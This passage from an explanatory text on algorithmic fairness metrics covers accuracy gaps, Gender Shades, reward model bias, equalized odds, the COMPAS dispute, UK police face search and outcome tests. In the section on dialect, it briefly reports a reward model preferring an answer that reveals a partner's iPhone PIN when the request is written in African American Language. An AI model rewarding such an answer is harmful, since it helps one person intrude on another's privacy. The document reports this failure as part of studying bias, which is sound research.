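In the census data, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the FNR gap between men and women by 40%. Chen and colleagues extrapolated this trend and estimated that gaps of about 0.04 in FNR and 0.08 in FPR would remain with unlimited data. One of their methods estimated the lowest achievable error to be 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women, which suggests that much of the remaining gap was due to noise. These estimates require strong assumptions, since no method can reliably measure noise in general.

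They also looked for the people on whom the model did worst. Among managers and executives, it missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. In other jobs the figures were 54% and 46%. A more detailed description of managerial jobs might therefore help more than another 10,000 records with the same columns.

A group's small share of the training data can't fully explain accuracy gaps, although people often blame it. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, white patients made up 71% of the data, but the model was not most accurate for them. Black and Hispanic patients had similar death rates but very different error rates. In another experiment, on book reviews, predictions were worse for female authors than for male ones, and the trend suggested that more data on the less represented gender could close the gap.

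If noise differs between groups, the best classifier will be less accurate for one of them. Chen and colleagues prove that equalizing the groups' expected error then requires either new information or added bias or variance. Equalizing accuracy can therefore mean making avoidable mistakes about the group that is easier to predict. *Toward a Fairness-Aware Scoring System for Algorithmic Decision-Making* contains an invented example with three men and three women who have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One scoring system is wrong about two of the men and none of the women. Another is wrong about two of each. Only the second has equal accuracy, but it makes two more mistakes about women and no fewer about men.

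For this reason, Chen and colleagues recommend finding out which part of the error differs between groups before constraining a model. But their method treats the recorded outcomes as correct. If the records are wrong more often for one group, collecting more records will not help.

### Gender Shades and later measurements

Equality of accuracy makes most sense when neither answer is better for the person and both mistakes are about equally bad. Recognition tasks often come close to this. In speech recognition, for example, an error is a problem for the speaker whichever word is wrong.

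The best-known test of this kind is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which examined software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in April and May 2017. Existing sets of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people (80% in one set and 86% in another), so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more balanced set, with photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the study counted the three darkest types as "darker".

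| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women were 21% of the people in the photographs but accounted for 61% to 72% of the mistakes. Comparing only men with women, or only darker with lighter skin, would have understated the disparity in accuracy. Face++ was wrong about 16.5% of darker-skinned people, but nearly all of those mistakes were about women.

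Photograph quality was a possible explanation, since the European portraits tended to be better. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were consistent and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. They found the same pattern there, and Microsoft's classifier misclassified only darker-skinned women.

The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would make it the false discovery rate (FDR). But the published numbers are consistent only if the error rate is the share of each group that the software mislabelled, which means the study did measure accuracy within groups. For Face++, mislabelling 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.7% of darker-skinned men gives an error of about 16% for darker-skinned people, close to the published figure. Calculating the error from the columns headed "true positive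 rate" would give about 13%.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Two companies that the first study had not tested did much worse, with error rates for darker-skinned women of about 31% for Amazon and about 23% for Kairos. This difference fits the idea that public criticism pushed the first three to improve. But the second test used the same faces as the first, so it can't show how well the improvements carried over to other people.

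In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, Elobaid (2026) tested four general-purpose models that accept text, images and sound. On one dataset, all four identified gender from images with at least 95% accuracy, and their accuracy for men and women differed by at most five percentage points. The models were much less accurate at estimating age. Three of them guessed age to within five years for 58% to 74% of 18-to-29-year-olds, but for only 8% to 32% of people aged 70 or over.

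Elobaid also asked the models whether two photographs showed the same person. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 80.1% of the time for Asian women and 94.5% for Black women and white men. With 120 samples per group, a figure near 80% has a margin of error of about seven points, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Accuracy is less suitable for this task, though, because it counts both kinds of error equally, when a missed match may lock someone out of a phone and a false match may get someone arrested.

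### Reward models

Equal accuracy suits preference prediction even better. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model. The reward model is trained on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer, and it is accurate on a pair if it gives the preferred answer the higher score. The order of the answers in a pair is arbitrary, so there is no natural positive class, and false positive and false negative rates have no clear meaning.

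Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, propose training reward models so that the expected probability of ranking the preferred answer higher is equal across groups. They call this demographic parity, which usually means equal shares of positive labels. Here a "positive" means agreeing with the human choice, so the requirement is in effect equality of accuracy.

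In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) measured such a gap. They took 1,843 prompts with paired answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and used software to rewrite them in African American Language, a variety of English. All 17 reward models they tested were less accurate on the rewritten texts, by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Because each text appeared in both versions, differences in subject matter can't explain the result. Awkward rewriting might explain some of it, since speakers had rated text from one of the rewriting tools at only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness.

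Some of these mistakes were more serious than others, but accuracy counts a safety failure the same as a trivial misjudgment. For example, when a request for a partner's iPhone PIN was in mainstream English, one reward model preferred a refusal, but when the request was in African American Language, the model preferred an answer that gave out the number.

Accuracy can also vary with the people a question is about. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested one reward model on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. The model's accuracy was 33% on questions about East Asian people and 50% on those about British people, and the differences across all groups were statistically significant.

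*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark from the same year, instead compared the average scores that reward models gave to different groups. It treated eight academic fields, including physics, economics and computer science, as social groups. For each field, Song and colleagues collected 2,000 papers, turned each title into a request for an abstract, and had eight reward models score the real abstract. They assumed that the abstracts were equally good in every field, so a fair model should give each field the same average score.

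Differences between fields were statistically significant for every model, and in each model at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields differed. Song and colleagues also divided the largest gap between two fields by the model's average score. This ratio was 10% and 12% for the two models that ranked highest on RewardBench, and between 40% and 263% in absolute value for the other six. They concluded that better reward models tend to be fairer.

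This tests for equal average scores rather than equal accuracy, because without a pair of answers to compare, no score can be right or wrong. The conclusion about better models is also doubtful. Many reward models have no meaningful zero point, so adding 10 to every score would change the percentages without changing any of the models' preferences. One model's figure was −112%, which is possible only because its average score was negative. On the study's other measure, which compares differences between fields with the variation within them, the top-ranked model had the second-largest disparity of the eight.

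Unequal average scores may not affect a language model trained on them. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) found that a reward model scored identical answers about 0.24 higher, on its own scale, when the prompt described a white or male person. GRPO, a common training method, compares only answers to the same prompt, so a constant bonus cancels out. The reward model also gave answers higher scores when they were paired with the version of the prompt they were written for. This preference does not cancel out, so it rewards the language model for tailoring its answers to a person's race or gender.

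## Equal false positive and false negative rates

Accuracy can hide differences in the kinds of mistakes a classifier makes, so many fairness criteria compare the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR) separately. Equal FPR, usually called predictive equality, means that people with a negative outcome are equally likely to be misclassified as positive in every group. Equal FNR, usually called equal opportunity, means that people with a positive outcome are equally likely to be misclassified as negative in every group. A classifier that meets both criteria satisfies equalized odds.

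Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, define equalized odds as independence of the classification Ŷ from the group G, given the true outcome Y. Someone who knows a person's true outcome learns nothing more about their classification from their group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls the same requirement error rate balance, and Berk and colleagues call it conditional procedure accuracy equality. Souverain and Égré connect it with the phrase "error rate parity".

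| What must be equal | Usual name | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | Predictive equality | Equal specificity, equal true negative rates |
| FNR | Equal opportunity | Equal sensitivity, equal recall, equal TPR |
| FPR and FNR | Equalized odds | Error rate balance, error rate parity, conditional procedure accuracy equality |
| FPR and FNR at every threshold | Separation | Equalized odds for scores |

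The name "equal opportunity" can mislead. Hardt and colleagues had in mind a desirable positive outcome, such as repaying a loan, so equal FNR gives people who would repay the same chance of getting a loan in each group. In criminal justice, the positive class is usually people who will reoffend, so equal FNR gives future reoffenders in each group the same chance of being missed. The requirement closest to the original idea is then equal FPR, which gives people who won't reoffend the same chance of being correctly classified in each group.

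A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues consider this a major advantage over demographic parity, which requires the same share of positive predictions in each group. A perfect classifier violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ between groups.

### From one threshold to all of them

Error rates that are equal at one threshold may be unequal at another. Suppose that group A has two positives, scored 0.9 and 0.4, and group B has two, scored 0.7 and 0.4. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier misses one positive in each group. At a threshold of 0.8, it still misses one in A but misses both in B.

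To rule this out, Hardt and colleagues apply their definition to the score R itself, requiring R to be independent of G given Y. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* calls this separation. If positives have the same score distribution in every group, the same share of each group's positives lies above any given threshold, so the TPRs are equal. The same argument applied to negatives gives equal FPRs.

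Identical ROC curves do not guarantee separation. If a lender added ten points to the score of everyone in one group, the ranking within that group would stay the same, and so would its ROC curve. But any shared threshold would now fall further along that curve, giving the group a higher FPR and a higher TPR. Raising the threshold by ten points for that group alone would restore its original rates.

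### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS gives defendants a risk score from 1 to 10 and labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In Broward County, Florida, officials used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the news site tested the scores in 2016. ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them with criminal records by name and date of birth. About 4% of the matches were wrong in a random sample of 400 cases. ProPublica counted defendants as reoffenders if the police arrested them for a new offence within two years, excluding traffic tickets and some minor violations. It classed both medium and high scores as "higher risk" because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies took more interest in them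 than in low scores.

The results for Black and white defendants were:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, rearrested (TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not rearrested (FP) | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, rearrested (FN) | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, not rearrested (TN) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% |
| FNR | 28% | 48% |
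| FDR | 37% | 41% |

ProPublica concluded from the gaps in FPR and FNR that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. The score for violent reoffending had a similar pattern, with an FPR of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. That score was also poor overall, since only a fifth of the people it flagged were later arrested for a violent crime.

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong test. It argued that a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both races, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with that label reoffended. It also argued that COMPAS ranked defendants about equally well within each race. A separate rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had failed to show racial bias.

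ProPublica had itself published the 63% and 59% figures, so the dispute was over whether they made the unequal error rates acceptable, not over the figures themselves. Chouldechova later proved that, when base rates differ, a tool whose positive labels are equally likely to be correct in both groups cannot also have equal FPRs and equal FNRs.

Several critics thought that ProPublica should have counted only scores of 8 or more as higher risk, rather than 5 or more. When ProPublica tried this, the FPR fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap shrank from 21 percentage points to 11, but the ratio between the two rates rose from about two to about three. Chouldechova found unequal error rates across the whole range of cut-offs. She also doubted that the higher cut-off suited the purpose, because it misses many more reoffenders, and published estimates put the cost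 of a miss at between 2.6 and more than 15 times that of a false alarm.

ProPublica also made a mistake in preparing the data. It dropped people without two years of follow-up if they had not reoffended, but kept them if they had. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculates that this raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake had little effect on the FPR and FNR, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. It had more effect on Northpointe's preferred measure, the reliability of the labels, because the excess of reoffenders made a higher-risk label look more reliable than it was. ProPublica's main finding therefore still held after the correction.

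### Who is harmed by each mistake

An unequal FPR does the most damage when a positive label brings a penalty. Chouldechova considers a simple rule that gives the maximum penalty to everyone with a high-risk label and the minimum to everyone else. Under this rule, the average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants who would not reoffend is

(maximum − minimum) × (FPR for Black defendants − FPR for white defendants).

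Suppose a higher-risk label meant 100 days in jail and a low-risk label meant none. With ProPublica's error rates, defendants who would not reoffend would spend an average of 45 days in jail if they were Black and 23 if they were white. Judges don't follow a rule this crude, so the real effect depends on how much the score influences them.

A false negative in this setting mostly harms the victim of the defendant's next crime, since the defendant goes free. Defendants would therefore naturally demand equal false positive rates, while the public may care more about the total number of false negatives than about how they divide between races.

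In lending, where a positive outcome means repaying, false negatives harm applicants who would have repaid, while false positives mainly harm the lender. This is why Hardt and colleagues suggested that equal false negative rates might be enough. However, false positives may also harm borrowers by leaving them with a debt they can't pay and a worse credit record.

In medicine, both kinds of error can harm the patient, so the case for comparing both rates is stronger. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) compares them for models that predict which patients will drop out of treatment for opioid addiction. After a false negative, the clinic loses its chance to step in early with reminders, counselling or help with transport. A false positive leads to unnecessary monitoring and takes staff time that another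 patient needs.

Their models overestimated the risk of dropping out for Black patients. In a criminal court, overestimating risk would clearly be harmful, but here it might bring Black patients extra support as well as extra scrutiny. A high score can also bring a benefit with some criminal justice tools. Chouldechova mentions the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which US federal courts use to direct efforts to reduce reoffending.

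### Equalizing the rates on the ROC plane

Hardt and colleagues' method adjusts the decisions of a finished classifier or score until the groups' error rates match. It plots each group as a point on the ROC plane, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis. Two groups have equalized odds when their points coincide, and equal FNRs when the points are at the same height.

The invented classifier for 2,000 people puts group A at (0.30, 0.90) and group B at (0.10, 0.40). Suppose only its yes-or-no labels are available. For group A, flagging nobody gives the point (0, 0), flagging everybody gives (1, 1), and reversing every label gives (0.70, 0.10). Choosing at random between these options and the original labels can produce any point inside the four-sided figure whose corners are these three points and (0.30, 0.90). Group B has its own figure, and both groups can reach any point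 where the two figures overlap. The method picks the shared point with the lowest total cost.

If all errors count equally, the best shared point here has an FPR of 1/7 and a TPR of 3/7. To reach it, the method keeps each positive prediction in group A with probability 10/21 and changes the rest to negative. In group B, it keeps all positive predictions and changes each negative one to positive with probability 1/21.

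The two groups now have equal error rates, but mistakes increase from 200 to about 357 in group A and from 200 to about 229 in group B. The share of positives that the classifier finds drops from 90% to 43% in A and rises only from 40% to 43% in B.

When the classifier outputs a score, the method can use a whole ROC curve for each group instead of one point. If the two original points lie on the same curve, lowering B's threshold can move B to A's point, (0.30, 0.90). This produces 460 mistakes in total instead of 586, and no labels are assigned at random.

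When the curves differ, they may meet only at their ends, where the classifier flags nobody or everybody. The method then randomises again, this time between two thresholds for the same group. People above the higher threshold always get a positive label, people below the lower one never do, and a weighted coin toss decides for those in between. Such mixtures can reach any point on a straight line between two points of the curve, and so any point in the region between the curve and the diagonal. The best shared points lie along the upper edge of the region common to all groups. At each FPR, this edge follows the lowest curve, so the classifier must perform as badly for every group as it does for the one it predicts worst at that FPR.

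Equal opportunity is easier to achieve because only the true positive rates, which are the heights on the ROC curves, have to match. A horizontal line crosses every group's curve, and each crossing point gives a fixed threshold for that group, so no randomness is needed.

Hardt and colleagues tested the method on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, divided into four racial groups. A person counted as defaulting if they were at least 90 days late on any account during the following 18 to 24 months. The test assumed that a lender makes money on a group of applicants if at least 82% of them do not default, so one bad loan costs the lender as much as missing about 4.6 good ones.

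| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With one threshold for everyone, Black applicants who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Equal opportunity removed that gap at a cost of 6.5 percentage points of profit. Equalized odds cost far more, because the lender could no longer take advantage of the score's better predictions for white applicants.

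The argument for imposing these costs is that a lender who loses money because its score works badly for a small group has a reason to collect better information about that group, which the applicants can't do themselves. Hardt and colleagues describe this as moving the burden of uncertainty from the applicants to the lender. But applicants still carry some of it under equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues say that lending becomes more cautious, and creditworthy people in every group find it slightly harder to get a loan.

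### Using group membership in decisions

The adjusted classifier needs each person's group as an input, so two applicants with the same score can get different decisions because they belong to different races. Zafar and colleagues designed their training method to avoid this disparate treatment.

The method is also legally risky. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on job-related tests. In other areas, whether a court would accept the method depends on the country and the kind of decision. A bank or hospital may also not know the race of the people it assesses.

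Hardt and colleagues use two imaginary lenders to show that the adjustment may or may not just remove discrimination that was already in the score. The first lender's score combines financial history with a stand-in for race, such as the languages an applicant speaks at home. Dropping the stand-in produces equalized odds, so the correction stops the lender from profiling people by race. The second lender uses only income, which differs between races and directly determines the chance of repayment. Its score also fails equalized odds, but the lender can correct it only by adjusting for race, which Hardt and colleagues compare to affirmative action.

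Hardt and colleagues then choose the numbers so that race, repayment, the original score and the corrected score have the same joint distribution in both cases. No comparison of error rates could distinguish the two lenders, although a judge might well treat them differently. For this reason, they recommend treating unequal error rates as a reason to investigate. They also advise using the adjustment only when better data and predictors are unavailable.

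### Low false positive rates in intensive care

Equalizing one rate while ignoring the other can make a classifier useless. In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) predicted deaths in intensive care using MIMIC-IV, a research database of anonymised records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. They trained a neural network on 17,883 stays and tested it on 4,400 others, 494 of which ended in death. They then tried several ways to make the model fairer, including reweighting, which gives some training records more weight than others.

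Reweighting brought the FPR close to zero for every ethnicity, gender and type of insurance, so the model would have passed a check for predictive equality alone. Its AUC was also good, as was its accuracy, though high accuracy was easy to reach because only 11% of the test stays ended in death. But its median TPR was only about 0.15 to 0.45 across ethnic groups, compared with about 0.70 to 0.96 for the original model and the other methods. This means it missed more than half of the deaths in every ethnic group.

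The high AUC suggests that the reweighted model still ranked patients well and that the threshold, which stayed at 0.5, was now too high. A lower threshold might have identified many of the missed deaths, but Noman and colleagues did not report one.

Their own method retrained the last part of the network on equal numbers of patients from each combination of ethnicity, gender and insurance. It reduced the false positive rate from about 0.31 to 0.23 for patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, and from about 0.23 to 0.18 for the other two insurance groups. The true positive rate stayed at around 0.8 or higher.

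Error rates still differed within broad groups. The retrained model identified 80.5% of the deaths among Black patients overall, but 94% among Black women on Medicare and 40% among Black women with private or other insurance. The 40% figure is weak evidence because it represents two of only five deaths, but error rates also varied among larger subgroups. Among patients whose ethnicity the database lists as "Other", the FPR was 0.28 overall and ranged from 0.21 to 0.37 in four subgroups of 117 to 207 people.

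### Police face search in the UK

British police use face recognition to identify people in pictures from security cameras, phones and doorbells. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs. The software returns a list of possible matches whose similarity to the picture exceeds a threshold.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software with pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, balanced by ethnicity and gender. The person was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent from it in 3,914. The TPR here is the share of the 3,513 searches that returned the right person, and the FPR is the share of the 3,914 that returned anyone.

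| Threshold | TPR: Asian | TPR: Black | TPR: White | FPR: Asian | FPR: Black | FPR: White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |

The choice of threshold determines which criterion the software fails. At 0.90 there are no false positives for anyone, so the software satisfies predictive equality, but it finds Asian people significantly more often than Black people. At 0.80 the TPRs are almost equal, but the FPR is about a hundred times higher for Asian and Black people than for White people. The exact ratio is unreliable because the White FPR is so close to zero, but chance can't explain the gap. Most of the false positives for Black people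 involved women, whose FPR at this threshold was 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men.

Separate thresholds for Black and White people would not fully solve the problem. At a threshold of 0.80, the software has a TPR of 98.7% and an FPR of 0.04% for White people. For Black people, even a threshold of 0.85 gives a lower TPR and a higher FPR, so the two groups have different ROC curves. Police would also have to guess an unknown person's ethnicity from the picture before searching.

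The National Physical Laboratory points out that a false match directly harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the picture. The two usually belong to the same demographic group. The laboratory estimated who would be falsely matched if the pictures had the same ethnic and gender mix as recent arrests. Asian men accounted for about 7% of the arrests but would make up 27% of the top false matches at a threshold of 0.70. White men accounted for about 69% of the arrests and would make up 29% of those false matches.

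Raising the threshold would reduce the gap in false positives. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the order a month later.

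The government and the police chiefs have refused to disclose the current threshold. But the Home Office says that, at the setting the police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the false positive rates differed widely between groups.

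The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that it says can run without significant differences between groups. The Home Office also relies on trained staff, who must check every possible match and look for other evidence before anyone acts on it. By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. A year later, the police inspectorate found that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead and that some had acted without enough further checks, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The inspectors also found the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

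## Errors among people given the same classification, and the ratio of the two errors

Equalized odds compares people who have the same true outcome, while other criteria compare people who received the same classification. Equality of the false discovery rate (FDR) requires positive classifications to be wrong equally often in every group, and equality of the false omission rate (FOR) requires the same of negative classifications.

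FDR equality is better known as predictive parity, or equal positive predictive value. Berk and colleagues call equality of both FDR and the false omission rate "conditional use accuracy equality", because people who use a prediction have only the prediction to rely on. Mayson calls the pair "overall predictive parity", so an author who writes "predictive parity" may mean one requirement or both.

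The main argument for these criteria is that a label should mean the same thing whoever receives it. If predictions of failure on parole are right more often for men than for women, a parole board has a reason to take them less seriously for women. If it did, it would treat people with the same label differently because of their sex.

### Why FDR and FPR can point in opposite directions

In the 2,000-person table, the FDR is 25% in group A and 50% in group B, although B has the lower FPR.

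The base rates explain this. Group A has one negative for every positive, and group B has four. Even a low FPR produces a lot of false positives among B's 800 negatives, and there are only 200 positives to set against them. The number of correct positive labels for each wrong one is

TP / FP = p / (1 − p) × TPR / FPR.

For A this is 1 × 0.9/0.3 = 3, and for B it is 1/4 × 0.4/0.1 = 1. The last fraction measures how strongly the label separates positives from negatives. It is higher in B, where positives are four times as likely as negatives to be flagged, than in A, where they are three times as likely. B's lower base rate outweighs this advantage. If half of B were positive and the FPR and FNR stayed the same, 20% of B's positive labels would be wrong.

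At B's actual base rate, an FDR of 25% would require positives to be twelve times as likely as negatives to get a positive label. Raising the threshold for B might achieve this, but the classifier would then miss more of B's positives than the 60% it misses now. In general, when base rates differ and the classifier is imperfect, conditional use accuracy equality and equalized odds cannot both hold.

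Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, worked out when separate thresholds are the best way to equalize the FDR. If the classifier performs only moderately better for one group than for another, every classifier that is as accurate as predictive parity allows uses one threshold per group. If performance differs widely, this may not hold, and predictive parity can lead to unfairness within a group. Suppose a lender could pick borrowers in one group who repay 95% of the time, but no selection in the other group would repay more than 70%. The lender could match the two rates by turning away some of the safest applicants in the first group and lending to riskier ones instead.

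FOR equality has a different weakness, which shows up when the positive outcome is rare. Mayson describes an analysis in which Berk and colleagues forecast new arrests for domestic violence within 21 months of an arraignment. The base rate was 11% for Black defendants and 6% for white defendants. When they designed the algorithm so that predictions of no rearrest were equally reliable for both races, the other error rates were far apart:

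| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 11% | 6% |
| FNR | 49% | 93% |
| FPR | 24% | 2% |

These figures imply an FOR of about 7% for Black defendants and 6% for white defendants. But clearing every white defendant would also have given an FOR of 6%. The algorithm met the criterion while finding almost none of the white defendants whom the police would rearrest.

COMPAS's error rates among people given the same label differed more between the races than Northpointe's defence suggests. Mayson says that the tool's high-risk and low-risk predictions were each correct equally often for both races. On ProPublica's counts, however, a higher-risk label was wrong slightly less often for Black defendants than for white ones, and a low-risk label was wrong for 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white ones. Both gaps mean that the police rearrested Black defendants somewhat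 more often than white defendants with the same label. Mayson therefore describes the labels as, if anything, more "generous" to Black defendants, which is the opposite of what the FPR suggests.

### The outcome test for human decisions

Economists were comparing groups in this way long before the dispute over COMPAS. Gary Becker proposed judging lenders by how often their loans were repaid, a method now called the outcome test. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) explain in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* that if minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the lender may be granting loans only to exceptionally qualified minority applicants. The test can reveal this double standard even if minority applicants are less creditworthy on average, because it compares only people who received loans.

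The same reasoning applies to police searches. If searches of one group turn up drugs or weapons less often, officers may be searching its members on weaker suspicion. Here, a search is the positive classification and carrying contraband is the positive outcome. The hit rate, the share of searches that find contraband, equals 1 − FDR, so requiring equal hit rates across groups is the same as requiring equal FDRs.

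Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

| Drivers | Stops | Share searched | Hit rate | FDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,227,214 | 3.1% | 32% | 68% |
| Black | 1,810,608 | 5.4% | 29% | 71% |
| Hispanic | 384,186 | 4.1% | 19% | 81% |
| Asian | 67,508 | 1.7% | 26% | 74% |

The outcome test indicated discrimination against all three minority groups, with the widest gap for Hispanic drivers. Comparing search rates did not indicate discrimination against Asian drivers, whom officers searched about half as often as white drivers. Both methods suggested discrimination against Black drivers in 57 of the 100 departments, but in 42, one method suggested discrimination against Black drivers and the other against white drivers.

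The outcome test is attractive partly because it needs so little data. Nobody knows what the drivers whom police didn't search were carrying, so the FPR, FNR and FOR can't be calculated from these records. Lending has the same problem, since applicants whom the bank refuses never get the chance to repay. Zafar and colleagues describe an earlier study of street stops in New York as finding a higher false positive rate for Black people, but records that cover only the people whom police stopped can give an FDR, not an FPR.

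A higher FDR suggests a lower bar for getting the positive label. This is bad for drivers and good for people who want a loan, so the group with grounds for complaint depends on whether the label is welcome. If groups A and B are loan applicants, a quarter of the loans to A and half of the loans to B end in default. The outcome test therefore suggests that the bank is stricter with A, even though it refuses a much larger share of the creditworthy applicants in B.

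Unequal hit rates don't prove a double standard, either. Simoiu and colleagues illustrate this problem, called infra-marginality, with a hypothetical example in which white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. An officer who searches everyone with at least a 10% chance, regardless of race, will have a hit rate of 75% for white drivers and 50% for Black drivers.

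### Treatment equality and the price of an error

Berk and colleagues also define treatment equality, which requires the ratio of false negatives to false positives to be the same in every group. This ratio uses the number of errors of each kind rather than their rates, so it depends on the base rate:

FN / FP = (p × FNR) / ((1 − p) × FPR).

In the 2,000-person table, the ratio is 50 to 150 (1:3) in group A and 120 to 80 (3:2) in group B. The classifier therefore violates treatment equality, although it makes 200 mistakes in each group.

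Suppose someone lowers the threshold for group B until the classifier misses 60 positives instead of 120 and wrongly flags 180 negatives instead of 80. The ratio of false negatives to false positives is now 1:3 in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B, original | Group B, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FN : FP | 1:3 | 3:2 | 1:3 |
| FNR | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| FPR | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.225 |
| FDR | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
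| FOR | 0.125 | 0.143 | 0.088 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Treatment equality now holds, but all four error rates differ between the groups, and so does accuracy, which was equal before. The criterion also doesn't limit the number of errors. A classifier that made 5 misses and 15 false alarms in one group of 1,000, and 50 misses and 150 false alarms in another, would satisfy it.

People usually care about the ratio because it implies how much weight each kind of error was given. If a classifier makes three false alarms for every miss, whoever chose the threshold seems to have judged a miss to be three times as bad as a false alarm. On this reading, the original classifier gives more weight to misses in group A and to false alarms in group B.

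Designers sometimes choose the ratio of false positives to false negatives deliberately. Stakeholders in the Philadelphia project judged a missed domestic violence arrest to be ten times worse than a false alarm, so Berk and colleagues built the algorithm to accept ten false positives rather than one more false negative. The English jurist William Blackstone favored the opposite ratio for criminal trials, holding that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Mayson also cites work that treats a missed violent reoffender as twice as bad as a false alarm.

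Treatment equality has some appeal because few people would openly defend weighing false alarms against misses differently for Black and white defendants. The implied weights can differ widely, as they do in the arraignment forecasts. The published rates work out at about four false alarms for every miss among Black defendants, and about three misses for every false alarm among white defendants. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman has built an argument about fairness on this balance of errors.

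Berk and colleagues chose the word "treatment" because the ratio can also be a policy lever, a setting that someone changes for one group to achieve another kind of equality. In their parole example, the algorithm makes 200 errors of each kind for women, but 400 false negatives and 200 false positives for men. They then retune it to make 200 errors of each kind for men too. This gives treatment equality and lowers the men's FOR from 0.57 to 0.40, equal to the women's. But the men's FNR falls from 0.40 to 0.20 while the women's stays at 0.40, so the algorithm is now better at identifying men who will fail on parole than women who will.

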